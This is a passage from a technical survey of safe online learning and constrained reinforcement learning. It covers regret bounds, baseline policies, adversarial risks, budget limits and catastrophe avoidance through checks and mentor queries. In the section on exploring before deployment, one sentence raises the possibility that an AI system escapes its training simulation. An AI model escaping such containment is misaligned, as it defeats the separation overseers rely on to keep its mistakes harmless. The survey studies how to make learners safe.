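Suppose the given baseline has a margin of 0.05. Early on, the optimistic margin of the new policy is 1, but under the highest plausible risks the policy exceeds the threshold by 0.5. The learner must then play the baseline 0.5/0.05 = 10 times, on average, for each run of the new policy. Later the optimistic margin has fallen to 0.9 and the pessimistic margin has risen to 0.46. The pessimistic margin is now more than half the optimistic one, so the search ends with a baseline whose margin is at least nine times the original.

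The new baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2, whichever test ends the search. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS from this baseline, which gives regret of order √T/ρ instead of √T/d.

The search takes order 1/(dρ) episodes, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. After n runs of new policies, the typical gap between the optimistic and pessimistic margins is about 1/√n. The search must end once the gap is below ρ/2, which takes about 1/ρ² runs. A run with gap Δ needs at most about Δ/d baseline episodes before it. Over all the runs, the gaps add up to about √n, or 1/ρ, so the learner needs about 1/(dρ) baseline episodes. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2, that is about 500 baseline episodes to safely carry out about 25 runs of new policies.

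The total regret of MA-OPS is therefore of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

For the same two margins, the three bounds compare as follows. The figures leave out everything except T, d and ρ.

| Episodes | S-OPS, original proof (√T/d²) | S-OPS, new proof (√T/d) | MA-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,500 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,500 |

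This comparison depends heavily on the size of the problem. With 10 steps per episode, 50 states, 4 actions and margins of d = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, the new S-OPS bound is 50,000√T plus 25 million and the MA-OPS bound is 12,500√T plus about 312 million, again without constants and logarithms. Regret can never exceed 10 per episode here, and the S-OPS bound only drops below that maximum after about 30 million episodes. The MA-OPS bound becomes the lower of the two only after about 59 million. Both algorithms may do far better in practice, but Zuo and Stradi's case for searching first rests on the theory, and in theory searching first improves the guarantee only in very long runs.

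### Why every safe learner pays this price

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They construct two pairs of nearly identical worlds, one pair for each term. Every world has one state, three actions, single-step episodes and a threshold of 1/2. The baseline action has a risk of 1/2 − d.

The first pair gives the √T/ρ term. One action has no loss, and its risk is 1/2 in one world and 1/2 + ε in the other, with ε = 1/(8√T). A third action has a risk of 1/2 − ρ but a loss of 1/2, as does the baseline. A difference of ε is too small to detect reliably in T episodes, so the learner has to act as if it were in the riskier world. To offset the possible excess risk, it must give the other two actions a total probability of at least ε/(ε + ρ) in every episode. In the safer world, this caution is unnecessary and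 causes a total regret of at least √T/(32ρ).

In the second pair, the baseline has a loss of 1, and the other two actions, A and B, have a loss of 0. The risks are as follows.

| | Risk in world 1 | Risk in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − d |
| Action A | 1/2 − ρ | 1/2 + 2ρ |
| Action B | 1/2 + 2ρ | 1/2 − ρ |

A learner that knew which world it was in would always play whichever of A and B is safe there and lose nothing. Without that knowledge, it must stay safe in both worlds, so it can play A or B with a combined probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d). With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is one episode in six. The baseline is the same in both worlds, so playing it doesn't help the learner tell them apart. Telling them apart takes about 1/ρ² = 100 observations of A or B, which means about 600 episodes, most with a loss of 1.

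The learner incurs this regret only because it has to learn the risks safely, since the losses in these worlds never change and it could know them all in advance. Adversarial losses do not increase the regret in terms of T, d and ρ. In fact, the older bounds that Zuo and Stradi list for CMDPs with a fixed loss distribution are worse, at √T/d plus a term of order 1/d².

The bounds match less closely than "optimal" may suggest, though. The constants in the proof are so small that, for d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the second pair guarantees a regret of only 0.87, far below the rough estimate of several hundred. The worlds also have only one state, so they don't show whether the factors for states and steps that dominate the upper bound are unavoidable.

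### What "safe in every episode" permits

The guarantee of S-OPS and MA-OPS covers the expected risk before the learner tosses its coin. In the first row of the earlier table, a learner with the safer baseline plays it 56% of the time. If w is accurate, the other 44% of episodes follow a policy with an expected risk of 2, twice the threshold. The average is exactly 1, so these papers define all the episodes as safe, including those that follow the riskier policy.

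After the toss, the actions, transitions and risks are also random. With the delivery robot's limit of 0.1 expected collisions per trip, a learner with zero violation may still have about 1,000 collisions in 10,000 trips. The threshold sets an acceptable expected rate of harm, and the theorem ensures that exploration does not exceed it. Because the limit applies to the expected collisions in each episode, a safe episode cannot offset an unsafe one, but a good chance of a harmless trip can still offset a smaller chance of a crash within the same episode.

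The coin toss also depends on an accurate value for the baseline's risk, β. Suppose the learner uses β = 0.2 when the true value is 0.8. With α = 1 and w = 2, it plays the baseline 56% of the time, and if w is accurate, the expected risk is about 1.33, which is above α. The algorithm takes β as given, so later data would not correct the error. Overestimating β only slows exploration.

### When every action must be safe

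A stricter rule would require each action to be safe by itself, without counting the chance that the coin might have chosen the baseline. In the second pair of worlds, either A or B is too risky and the learner does not know which, so under this rule it cannot try either. It must play the baseline forever, with a regret of 1 per episode.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove this in general. Suppose the learner knows a set of safe actions, and even knowing every risk in that set would not show that any action outside it is safe. If every action in the set is at least c worse than the best safe action, every safe learner has regret of at least cT. Their learner sees all losses after each round, so bandit feedback on losses does not cause this linear regret.

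The learner needs a safe action that gives information about the others. For a finite set of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two possible risk functions differ noticeably on at least one known safe action, so the learner can identify the true function without leaving the safe set.

Linear risks offer a more natural solution. Suppose an action is a combination of drug doses and the risk grows in proportion to the doses. The learner picks a promising combination and, if it can't yet confirm that the combination is safe, scales all the doses down until it can. It learns about larger doses from the smaller ones, so the set of combinations it knows to be safe grows. If every combination up to size b is safe at the start, the regret with linear losses is of order (n/b)√T for n drugs, ignoring logarithmic factors. So b plays the role of the margin. When b shrinks to 0, the only safe action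 left is to give no drugs, which teaches the learner nothing about them.

In a Markov decision process, a harmless action may still lead to a state where no action is safe. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires every transition to stay within the threshold. Its learner works backwards from the last step of the episode and rules out an action if any state it might lead to has no action that looks safe. Even a 1% chance of reaching such a state rules out the action, whereas a threshold on expected risk might allow it.

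The learner needs more knowledge under the stricter rule. It starts with a safe route that covers every state the route might reach, and it must know which next states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain that if the learner wrongly believes an action might lead to a dangerous state, it never tries the action and may miss the best policy. If it overlooks a dangerous state, it may end up there. With this knowledge, regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes and scales inversely with a safety margin. But the rewards in their problem are known and fixed, so the result does not show that a learner can combine this level of safety with adversarial losses.

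### When no safe policy is known

Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that a learner without a baseline cannot achieve sublinear regret while staying safe in every round, even in a simple bandit with fixed distributions.

SV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, plays the optimistic candidates directly, without a coin toss. They prove that both its regret and its positive violation are of order √T. The algorithm requires that some safe policy exists, but it doesn't need a safety margin. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, obtain √T bounds on regret and violation even when the learner has to estimate the threshold, though they let safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

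If some policy has a positive margin, the learner can find its own baseline during an initial phase and confine its violations to that phase. In CV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, two algorithms play against each other during this phase. One chooses policies to reduce risk, while the other puts weight on whichever threshold the policies breach most. The phase ends when the observed slack is clearly larger than the possible error. The learner then uses a random mix of the policies it has played as its baseline and switches to S-OPS. With high probability, this baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2, and every later episode is safe.

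The total violation does not grow with T, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the bound allows a very long initial phase. The bound on the phase's length is of order 1/ρ⁴, which is 625 episodes for ρ = 0.2 before including the constant, itself a fourth power. For episodes of 10 steps and δ = 0.05, one term of the constant is enough to bring the bound to about five trillion episodes.

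## When the risks change too: a guaranteed share of the best reward

S-OPS and MA-OPS work because risks follow a fixed distribution that the learner can estimate. It may be unclear whether this assumption holds. For example, the risk of a delivery route might follow a stable pattern, or it might depend on traffic that changes for reasons the learner never observes. In the second case, an algorithm that relies on a fixed risk distribution has no guarantee.

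Several researchers have therefore looked for a single algorithm that handles both fixed risks and risks set by an adversary. If the risks are fixed, its regret and violation should be of order √T. If an adversary sets them, no learner can in general achieve this against the best plan that is safe on average, so the algorithm guarantees a share of that plan's reward instead.

### Where the share comes from

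Suppose net risk never exceeds +1, and the learner has a safe action whose net risk is −ρ or lower in every round. Take any other plan, follow it with probability w, and play the safe action otherwise. Even if the other plan has a net risk of +1, the net risk of the mix is at most

w × 1 − (1 − w) × ρ

This is zero when w = ρ/(1 + ρ), so a mix with that weight is safe in every round, whatever the adversary does. If rewards are never negative, the mix earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of what the other plan earns.

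The safe action can also be a random mix of actions or a whole policy, as long as the same mix or policy keeps its margin in every round. The largest such margin is the Slater margin for this problem. A margin of 0.01 gives a guaranteed share of about 1%, 0.1 gives 9%, and 0.25 gives 20%. If net risk lies between −1 and +1, the share cannot exceed one half.

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* to explain why existing algorithms achieve the share. Any learner with low regret against plans that are safe in every round also has low regret against the mix. The algorithm of Sun and colleagues, for example, competes with such plans, so it earns the share, apart from its regret of order √T.

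### The two futures with a positive margin

Suppose the safe action in the two-futures game has a net risk of −0.25 instead of 0, and everything else stays the same. The risky action still earns 1 per round at a net risk of +1 for the first 500 rounds. After that, it earns nothing, and its net risk is −1 in future A and +1 in future B.

In future A, always taking the risky action still earns 500 and is safe on average. With ρ = 0.25, the mix takes the risky action 20% of the time. It earns 100 in both futures and is safe in every round.

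A learner that only has to be safe at the end can do somewhat better. Suppose it takes the risky action in a fraction α of the first 500 rounds. In future B, it should then play only the safe action, and its total net risk is

500α − 0.25 × 500(1 − α) − 0.25 × 500 = 625α − 250

This is at most 0 if α is at most 0.4. The two futures look the same until halfway, and there is nothing to earn after that. A learner with no violation in future B therefore earns at most 200 in future A.

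| Share α of risky rounds in the first half | Reward in future A | Regret in future A | Total net risk in future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 | −125 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 350 | 150 | 187.5 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 375 |

The margin helps, because without it a learner with no violation in future B could earn nothing in future A. But for every α, either the regret or the violation is still at least 166, which is about T/6. For any margin below 1, the same calculation shows that the learner's share in this game is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), so the simple mix is within a factor of two of the best possible result.

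### A primal-dual method for both cases

*Online Learning in CMDPs* (Stradi, Germano and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes with adversarial risks. Its algorithm, PDGD-OPS, works without being told whether the risks are fixed or adversarial. Like EXP4.R, it is a primal-dual method, with one learner for the decisions and another for the weight on risk. In PDGD-OPS, the first learner takes gradient steps on an occupancy measure, and the second keeps the weight between 0 and T^(1/4).

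The main difficulty is showing that the Lagrange multiplier on risk does not grow too large, since a large multiplier magnifies the first learner's errors. Suppose the multiplier stays near some high value λ for a stretch of episodes. A policy with a margin of ρ scores at least λρ per episode on the combined objective, and the first learner must do nearly as well. Its reward is at most L in an episode of L steps, so if λρ is well above L, it can come close to that score only if its net risk is negative, which lowers the multiplier.

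This argument works only if the first learner has low regret over every stretch of consecutive episodes. Low regret over the whole run is not enough, because good early results could offset bad ones while the penalty was high. Stradi and colleagues chose gradient descent for this reason.

The algorithm has one guarantee for each case:

- **Fixed risk distribution:** regret and violation are both of order √T, multiplied by a factor of order 1/ρ². If the margin is too small, or zero, both are of order T^(3/4). The rewards may be fixed or adversarial.
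- **Adversarial risks:** the learner earns a share of order ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward of the best policy that is safe on average. The violation is again of order √T, multiplied by a factor of order 1/ρ². Here a single policy must keep the margin ρ in every episode.

Both guarantees let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, and the learner must see the rewards and risks of all state-action pairs after each episode. The learner does not need to know ρ, unlike in Castiglioni and Celli's earlier framework for problems without states.

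How large ρ must be depends on the length of the run. The √T bounds and the guarantee for adversarial risks require

ρ ≥ L × √(20m) / T^(1/8)

where m is the number of thresholds. With one threshold, single-step episodes and ρ = 0.25, this takes about 10 billion episodes. With ρ = 0.1, it takes 16 trillion. The algorithm may work well much sooner, but the theorem does not show it.

Longer episodes also weaken the mixing argument. An episode of L steps can have a net risk of L. If ρ is the margin for the whole episode, the safe share is therefore ρ/(L + ρ). With 10 steps and a margin of 0.25, the share is about 2%, compared with 20% for a single step.

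### Estimating risk differently when something seems wrong

In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) present WC-OPS, an algorithm that doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. Like S-OPS, it picks policies from an optimistic set, but it plays them directly and needs no baseline. It needs only bandit feedback, and the rewards can be adversarial.

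Fixed and adversarial risks call for different estimates. If the risks are fixed, the plain average of all observations is best. If an adversary changes them, old observations can mislead, so the learner should give more weight to recent ones. WC-OPS decides between these by watching its own violation. While the total observed net risk stays below a limit of order √T, it uses the plain average. Above the limit, each new observation gets a weight of

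(1 + excess) / number of visits

where the excess is the amount by which the total is over the limit. On the hundredth visit to a state-action pair, a new observation normally has a weight of 1%. With an excess of 19, it has a weight of 20%.

If the risks are fixed, the total stays below the limit with high probability, so WC-OPS keeps using the plain average. Its regret, violation and positive violation are then all of order √T, with no safety margin required. If the risks are adversarial, its violation is still of order √T, but safe episodes may offset unsafe ones. (Some policy still has to be safe.)

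The comparator for adversarial risks is the policy with the highest reward, even if it ignores the threshold completely. The mixing argument works with this comparator as well as with a safe one, because it doesn't require the other plan to be safe. In future B, the unrestricted best plan earns 500 and has a total net risk of 1,000. The mix earns 100, or 20% of the best plan's reward.

In return, the definition of the margin is stricter, because every state-action pair that the safe policy might use must be at least ρ below the threshold in every episode. For example, a policy with a net risk of −0.9 in its first step and +0.1 in its second has a margin of 0.8 over the whole episode, which PDGD-OPS could use. It has no margin by the stricter definition because its net risk in the second step is above zero.

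The constants are again large. With one state, two actions, one threshold, 10,000 rounds and a failure parameter δ of 0.05, the limit that triggers the new weights is about 20,000. The violation can never exceed 10,000, so WC-OPS would use the plain average throughout, even against an adversary. The bound on violation falls below the largest possible violation only after roughly 450,000 rounds.

### What the experiments test

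Stradi and colleagues tested WC-OPS on small artificial decision processes, with about ten runs per experiment. They compared it with algorithms for fixed risks and with a greedy method that uses averages without error bounds.

- **Fixed rewards and risks:** WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP, a strong method designed for this case, and less than a primal-dual method. In the main experiment, its violation was also clearly lower than theirs.
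- **Adversarial rewards, fixed risks:** it had less regret than OptCMDP and a similar violation.
- **Adversarial rewards and risks:** it did much better than the greedy method when measured against a share of the best reward, with a similar violation.

The first result is useful because it suggests that protecting against an adversary need not hurt performance much when there is none. The third is weaker evidence because the greedy method has no guarantee and the experiment included no comparison with PDGD-OPS or any other method designed for adversarial risks. Since the greedy method's violation was similar, the experiment also does not show that the changing weights kept the learner safer.

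### Counting every breach

When the risks are adversarial, neither PDGD-OPS nor WC-OPS bounds the positive violation. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) bound it in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* by using the comparator that is safe in every episode. They argue that average safety means little under strict constraints because it does not make any individual episode safe.

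Zhu and colleagues apply the exponential penalty of Sinha and Vaze to occupancy measures in their algorithm, OMDPD. It also uses the latest slope as a prediction of the next one, which helps when the problem changes slowly. They report regret and positive violation of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, without a safety margin or baseline policy.

In the two-futures game with a margin of 0.25, the best plan that is safe in every round is the 20% mix, which earns 100. Guaranteeing the full reward of this plan is therefore the same as guaranteeing 20% of the best reward. More generally, if some policy has a positive margin, OMDPD's guarantee implies a share of the best reward by the mixing argument, and OMDPD also bounds positive violation.

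OMDPD needs better information than WC-OPS, though. When the risks are adversarial, it requires the risk of every state-action pair after each episode. Zhu and colleagues also assume that rewards follow a fixed distribution. They show that regret no longer grows with the number of episodes if the reward function never changes and a simulator provides accurate estimates of the rewards and transitions.

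### Budgets that run out

Guaranteeing the same share however long the run lasts depends on being able to recover from risk. In a bandit problem with knapsacks, the learner has a fixed budget that actions can use up but never refill, and the game ends when the budget is gone. In *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2019), Immorlica and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the best fixed mix of actions earns at most log T times as much as their learner, ignoring constants, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

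An example shows where the logarithm comes from. A learner has 100 units of budget for 10,000 rounds, divided into 100 phases of 100 rounds each. Taking an action uses 1 unit and earns a reward of 0.01 in the first phase, 0.02 in the second, and so on up to 1 in the last. But after any phase, the reward may drop to zero for good.

If they stop after phase k, a good fixed plan is to use the action in one round out of every k. This spends the whole budget by then and earns (k + 1)/2. A learner that wants at least a fraction 1/c of this, whenever the payments stop, has to earn 1/c in the first phase and another 1/(2c) in each later phase. That takes 100/c units in the first phase and 50/(ck) units in each later phase k. The total is

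(100 + 50 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)) / c ≈ 309/c

The learner has a budget of only 100 units, so c must be at least 3.09, and the learner can guarantee at most about 32% of the best fixed plan's reward. With the same budget and a million rounds, there are 10,000 phases, and the limit falls to about 19%, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like the logarithm of the number of phases.

If the budget grew with the length of the run, the number of phases in this example would stay at 100 and the limit at 32%. A threshold on average risk makes the budget grow this way, since every extra round adds to the total risk allowed.

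### Guarantees that worsen gradually

PDGD-OPS and WC-OPS have one guarantee for fixed risks and a much weaker one for adversarial risks. If the risks change in even a few episodes, the stronger guarantee no longer applies. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues address this in *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* with guarantees that depend on how far the environment departs from a fixed distribution. An earlier version of the paper is titled *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*.

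They call their measure corruption and write it C. To compute it for risks:

1. Choose one fixed risk for each state-action pair.
2. In each episode, add up the differences between these fixed risks and the actual expected risks.
3. Sum over all episodes, and choose the fixed risks that make this total as small as possible.

With several thresholds, only the largest difference in each episode counts. The same calculation for rewards gives a second figure, and C is the larger of the two.

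Suppose a corridor has an expected risk of 0.1 in 9,800 episodes and 0.6 in the other 200, and nothing else changes. The best fixed value is 0.1, so C = 200 × 0.5 = 100. If the risk were 0.6 in half of the 10,000 episodes, C would be 2,500.

Regret and positive violation are both of order √T + C, even under bandit feedback. Regret is measured against the best policy that is safe on average. With C = 100 and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 200, or 0.02 per episode, ignoring constants and the size of the problem. With C = 2,500, it is about 2,600, or 0.26 per episode. The bound is consistent with the impossibility result, because C can grow in proportion to T, and then the bound does too.

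If the learner knows C, it can add C/N + C/T to the usual margin of error for a state-action pair it has visited N times. With C = 100, N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, this adds 0.11. The learner then plays the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that look safe under optimistic estimates.

If C is unknown, the algorithm runs several copies of this method with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes 14 copies for 10,000 episodes. A second algorithm chooses which copy to follow in each episode, based on the copy's reward and a penalty for estimated positive violation. The penalty must be large enough that breaching the threshold never gives a net gain. With one threshold, L/ρ per unit of violation is enough, because mixing the safest policy into a policy that exceeds the threshold by v, with probability v/(v + ρ), removes the breach and loses at most Lv/ρ in reward. A large penalty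 does not discourage acceptable risk, because it applies only to risk above the threshold. The algorithm needs a lower bound on ρ to set the penalty.

The bound also depends on the size of the problem. Even when C is known, each unit of C adds about 2,800 to the bound, before constants, for a process with 50 states and 4 actions that runs for a million episodes. The guarantee therefore worsens steadily as C grows, and it can worsen quickly.

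### Counting only changes in risk

Because C includes changes in reward, the bound gives no useful guarantee when the rewards are fully adversarial, even if the risks never change and regret of order √T is therefore possible. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints* removes this weakness for bandit problems without states by counting only changes in risk.

In future B of the two-futures game, the rewards change but the risks do not, so the new C is 0. In future A, the risky action's net risk switches from +1 to −1 halfway through, so C equals the full 1,000 rounds.

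The comparator is still the best plan that is safe on average, and the bounds cover positive violation. If the learner sees the losses and risks of all arms after each round, its regret is of order √T + C/ρ and its positive violation is of order √T + C, up to logarithms. The theorems give explicit constants, and the table shows the bounds per round for a million rounds, four arms, one threshold, ρ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05.

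| Corruption C | Bound on average regret | Bound on average positive violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | above 1, so uninformative | 0.23 |

A single arm whose risk is off by 0.5 in 2,000 of the million rounds is enough to give C = 1,000.

The learner does not need to know C. It builds its set of permitted plans as though the risks were fixed, which may exclude the best plan early on. But in round t, the set still contains a mix that follows the best plan with weight

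ρ / (ρ + 2C/t)

This is the earlier share ρ/(1 + ρ) with the worst net risk of 1 replaced by 2C/t. For ρ = 0.25 and C = 100, the share is 11% after 100 rounds, 56% after 1,000 and 93% after 10,000. It rises towards 100% because a fixed amount of corruption matters less as data accumulate. The learner must track this changing target, so it always keeps a small probability on every arm, which lets it shift probability between arms quickly.

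The same rates hold if the learner sees only the chosen arm's loss but still sees every arm's risk. If it sees both loss and risk only for the chosen arm, the regret bound rises to order √T + C√T. The learner may rarely have tried the arms in the best plan, so a small amount of corruption can distort its estimates of them for a long time. The algorithm therefore starts by trying every arm about √T times, whatever its risk. It also requires a single arm that is safe in every round.

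More exploration reduces the regret but adds violation. With 10,000 rounds and C = 100, ignoring constants:

- trying each arm 100 times gives a regret bound of about 10,000, which is useless, and a positive violation of about 200
- trying each arm 1,000 times gives a regret bound of about 2,000 and a positive violation of about 1,100

Stradi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that when C is of order √T, any algorithm with positive violation of order √T must sometimes have regret that grows faster than √T.

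### When a fixed share is worth having

Guaranteeing a fixed share of the best reward is useful if the safe action earns little and has a large margin. For an advertiser, the safe action is not bidding, which spends and earns nothing. If the threshold allows average spending of half the maximum, not bidding has a net risk of −0.5 and the worst net risk is +0.5. The mixing argument then guarantees half of the best reward, which is far better than not bidding.

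When the margin is small, the theorem guarantees only a small share of the best reward, and one bad round can make the margin small. If the safe action has a net risk of −0.5 in all 10,000 rounds, the guaranteed share is 33%. If its net risk is −0.01 in just one of those rounds, the guaranteed share falls to 1%, although the problem is almost the same. The learner may still earn much more than that.

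The guarantee can also be useless when the safe action is already good. Suppose the safe action earns 0.8 per round, the best plan earns 0.9 and the share is 20%. The guarantee is then 0.18 per round, much less than the learner would get by always playing safe. This is partly due to how the theorems state the guarantee. A mix that plays the best plan 20% of the time and the safe action 80% of the time earns 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82. Stradi and colleagues prove low regret for WC-OPS against such mixes, but then drop the safe policy's reward to simplify the formula.

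Keeping that reward gives a more informative guarantee. Apart from its regret, the learner improves on the safe policy by at least a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the difference between the safe policy's reward and the best policy's. This version also works when rewards can be negative. If a parked delivery robot loses 1 per round in missed orders and the best plan earns 1, a mix that puts 20% weight on the best plan and the rest on parking earns −0.6, which is a fifth of the way from −1 to 1 but still a loss.

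## Catastrophes that cannot be averaged away: checking actions and asking for help

The learners in the previous sections can breach the threshold and carry on. A total violation of order √T is a good result for them because the average violation per round shrinks as T grows. But if a breach is a fatal crash, there may be no later rounds to average over. A learner that faces such harm needs a stricter target and a way to learn about dangerous actions without taking them. It might accept a penalty to check an action first, or ask a mentor what to do.

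### Why a small average is not enough

Suppose each of 1,000 rounds carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The average risk of 0.001 would satisfy almost any threshold, but the chance of surviving all 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. When the risk in each round is small, the chance of survival is roughly exp(−total risk), so it depends on the total risk rather than the average. The table applies this to 10,000 rounds with the risk spread evenly.

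| How total risk grows with T | Total risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | less than 1 in 10^43 |
| ln T | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| stays at 1 | 1 | 37% |
| T^(−1/4) | 0.1 | 90% |

Even if the total risk doesn't grow with the length of the run, which would be an excellent result for constraint violation, the chance of catastrophe is still 63%. For survival to become nearly certain, the total has to be smaller in longer runs. Because the total can't fall during a run, a learner that expects a long run has to be more careful from the first round.

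An alternative is to count a catastrophe as a very large loss and use an ordinary algorithm. Let the risk tolerance τ be the chance of catastrophe that cancels one unit of reward. An action with reward R and a chance C of catastrophe then has a net payoff of R − C/τ. If τ is 10^−20, certain catastrophe subtracts 10^20 from the payoff. Standard regret bounds grow in proportion to the range of the payoffs, so the bound after T rounds is of order √T/τ. The average bound per round doesn't fall below one unit of reward until about 10^40 rounds have passed.

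### Looking for trouble before deployment

*Online Learning 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI alignment research), describes Jessica Taylor's idea for removing the factor 1/τ. The learner has a set of arms, each of which recommends an action for every input. In an exploration phase, it may try catastrophic actions, because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate them. It then chooses one arm to deploy.

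If only one input in a million is dangerous, random sampling will rarely show which arms handle dangerous inputs badly. So the learner also draws inputs from a guess about where each arm is likely to fail. The guess needs only a grain of truth, meaning it may understate the probability of a dangerous input by at most a known factor a. With a = 100, at least about one in 100 draws from the guess is dangerous, however rare such inputs are in ordinary use. The number of exploration steps depends on a instead of 1/τ.

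According to the post, such a guess may be very hard to find for every arm and every input, and separating the phases might fail. If an AI system could escape from its training simulation, its mistakes during exploration would no longer be harmless.

### Check or deploy

The same idea can work against an adversary, without separate phases. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner assigns a probability to each of K arms.
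2. The adversary sees these probabilities and sets the reward and the risk of catastrophe for every arm.
3. The learner draws an arm, then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to check the arm or deploy it.

Deploying an arm earns the net payoff but reveals nothing. To observe the arm's reward and risk, the learner must check it instead, which earns nothing.

To keep the range of payoffs small, the learner caps the penalty at z, so the net payoff becomes R − min(C/τ, z). This would normally be dangerous, because the cap makes a fatal action look no worse than a moderately risky one. The learner compensates by checking with probability at least min(1, C/(zτ)), and always at least γ so that it keeps learning about arms that seem safe. For τ = 10^−6, z = 10 and γ = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

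| Risk of catastrophe | Full penalty | Capped penalty | Minimum chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.000005 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 10 | 100% |

The last two actions have the same capped penalty, although one is 50,000 times as dangerous. This is harmless because the learner always checks both and deploys neither.

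### Where the exponent 5/6 comes from

The learner runs Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, on estimates of the capped payoffs. These are the usual bandit estimates, which here divide by the probability of a check, and they lie between −z/γ and 1/γ. We assume that one arm never has any risk, and we leave out constants and the number of arms.

1. **Regret on the capped payoffs.** This is proportional to the range of the estimates, so it is of order (z/γ)√T. Call it B.
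2. **Number of checks.** The riskless arm never has a negative payoff, so the learner's total capped payoff is at least −B. Its rewards add up to at most T, so its capped penalties add up to at most T + B. The risk-based chance of a check is the capped penalty divided by z, which makes at most (T + B)/z checks on average. The minimum rate adds at most γT.
3. **Regret on the real payoffs.** Each check gives up at most one unit of reward, so the real regret is at most B plus the number of checks.

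Regret and checks are therefore both at most of order

(z/γ)√T + T/z + γT

A larger cap z or a smaller γ means fewer checks but noisier estimates. If z = T^x and γ = T^(−y), the three terms have exponents x + y + 1/2, 1 − x and 1 − y. These all equal 5/6 when x = y = 1/6. So the regret and the number of checks are both of order T^(5/6), and the bound no longer depends on τ.

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the number of checks and the regret are each about 100,000. With the proof's constants, four arms, perfect estimates of risk and a 5% chance of failure, it takes more than ten million rounds for the regret bound to become better than that of a learner that checks in every round. The bound's exponent can probably be improved too. In similar games, where the learner must also give up reward to get useful information, regret typically grows as T^(2/3).

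### What the learner must already know

The check has to come before the harm, so the learner must decide how often to check before the adversary reveals C. It must estimate the required probability of a check and never underestimate it.

Most of the safety comes from the assumption that the learner always checks an action whose risk is zτ or more. Every action it deploys therefore has a risk below zτ, whatever the bandit algorithm does. With τ = 10^−20 and z = 10, the total risk over a million rounds is below 10^−13. Learning only helps the learner get more reward and check less often.

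It also means that the adversary is weaker than it first appears, because it can change the risks in every round but cannot hide them. If a fatal action ever came with a risk estimate of zero, the learner would check it only at the minimum rate, and if that rate were 10%, it would deploy the action nine times out of ten.

The estimates also must not be much too high. Their sum may be at most a constant H times the sum of the ideal probabilities. Taken literally, this rules out even one false alarm if the arms the learner chose were never dangerous, because the ideal probabilities then sum to zero. The proof would still work with additional false alarms if they added up to no more than about T^(5/6).

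Such estimates might come from the approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which considers estimating a bound on risk that depends on the context. Such a bound could keep the estimates from being too low, but it would also have to be tight enough to prevent constant checking. Otherwise the learner would need a great deal of data, perhaps labelled by people or produced in simulations.

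The riskless arm, like the safe mix that Sun and colleagues require, is a strong assumption because a drone in flight, for example, may have no harmless option.

### Learning from a mentor

A check in this model reveals the probability of a catastrophe, but usually we only find out whether one happened, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. When a car gets through a junction safely, we learn little about whether its chance of a crash was 0.1% or zero. The learner in their paper therefore never sees payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system or a backup driver in a robotic car.

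In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows it what to do, and the learner does that. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run:

survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to tend to zero as runs get longer, whereas ordinary online learning requires only the average regret to do so. They also want the number of questions to grow sublinearly with the length of the run, so that the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient.

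To act without asking, the learner has to apply old advice to new inputs. The theory assumes that the risk of doing so differs from the risk of the mentor's own choice for the new input by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. With L = 1 and inputs 0.001 apart, reusing the advice adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. Within this limit, the payoffs can change from round to round, but the mentor's policy stays fixed. An adversary therefore cannot make old advice dangerous for nearby inputs unless the mentor's own choice there becomes dangerous too.

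### Why a few questions are not enough

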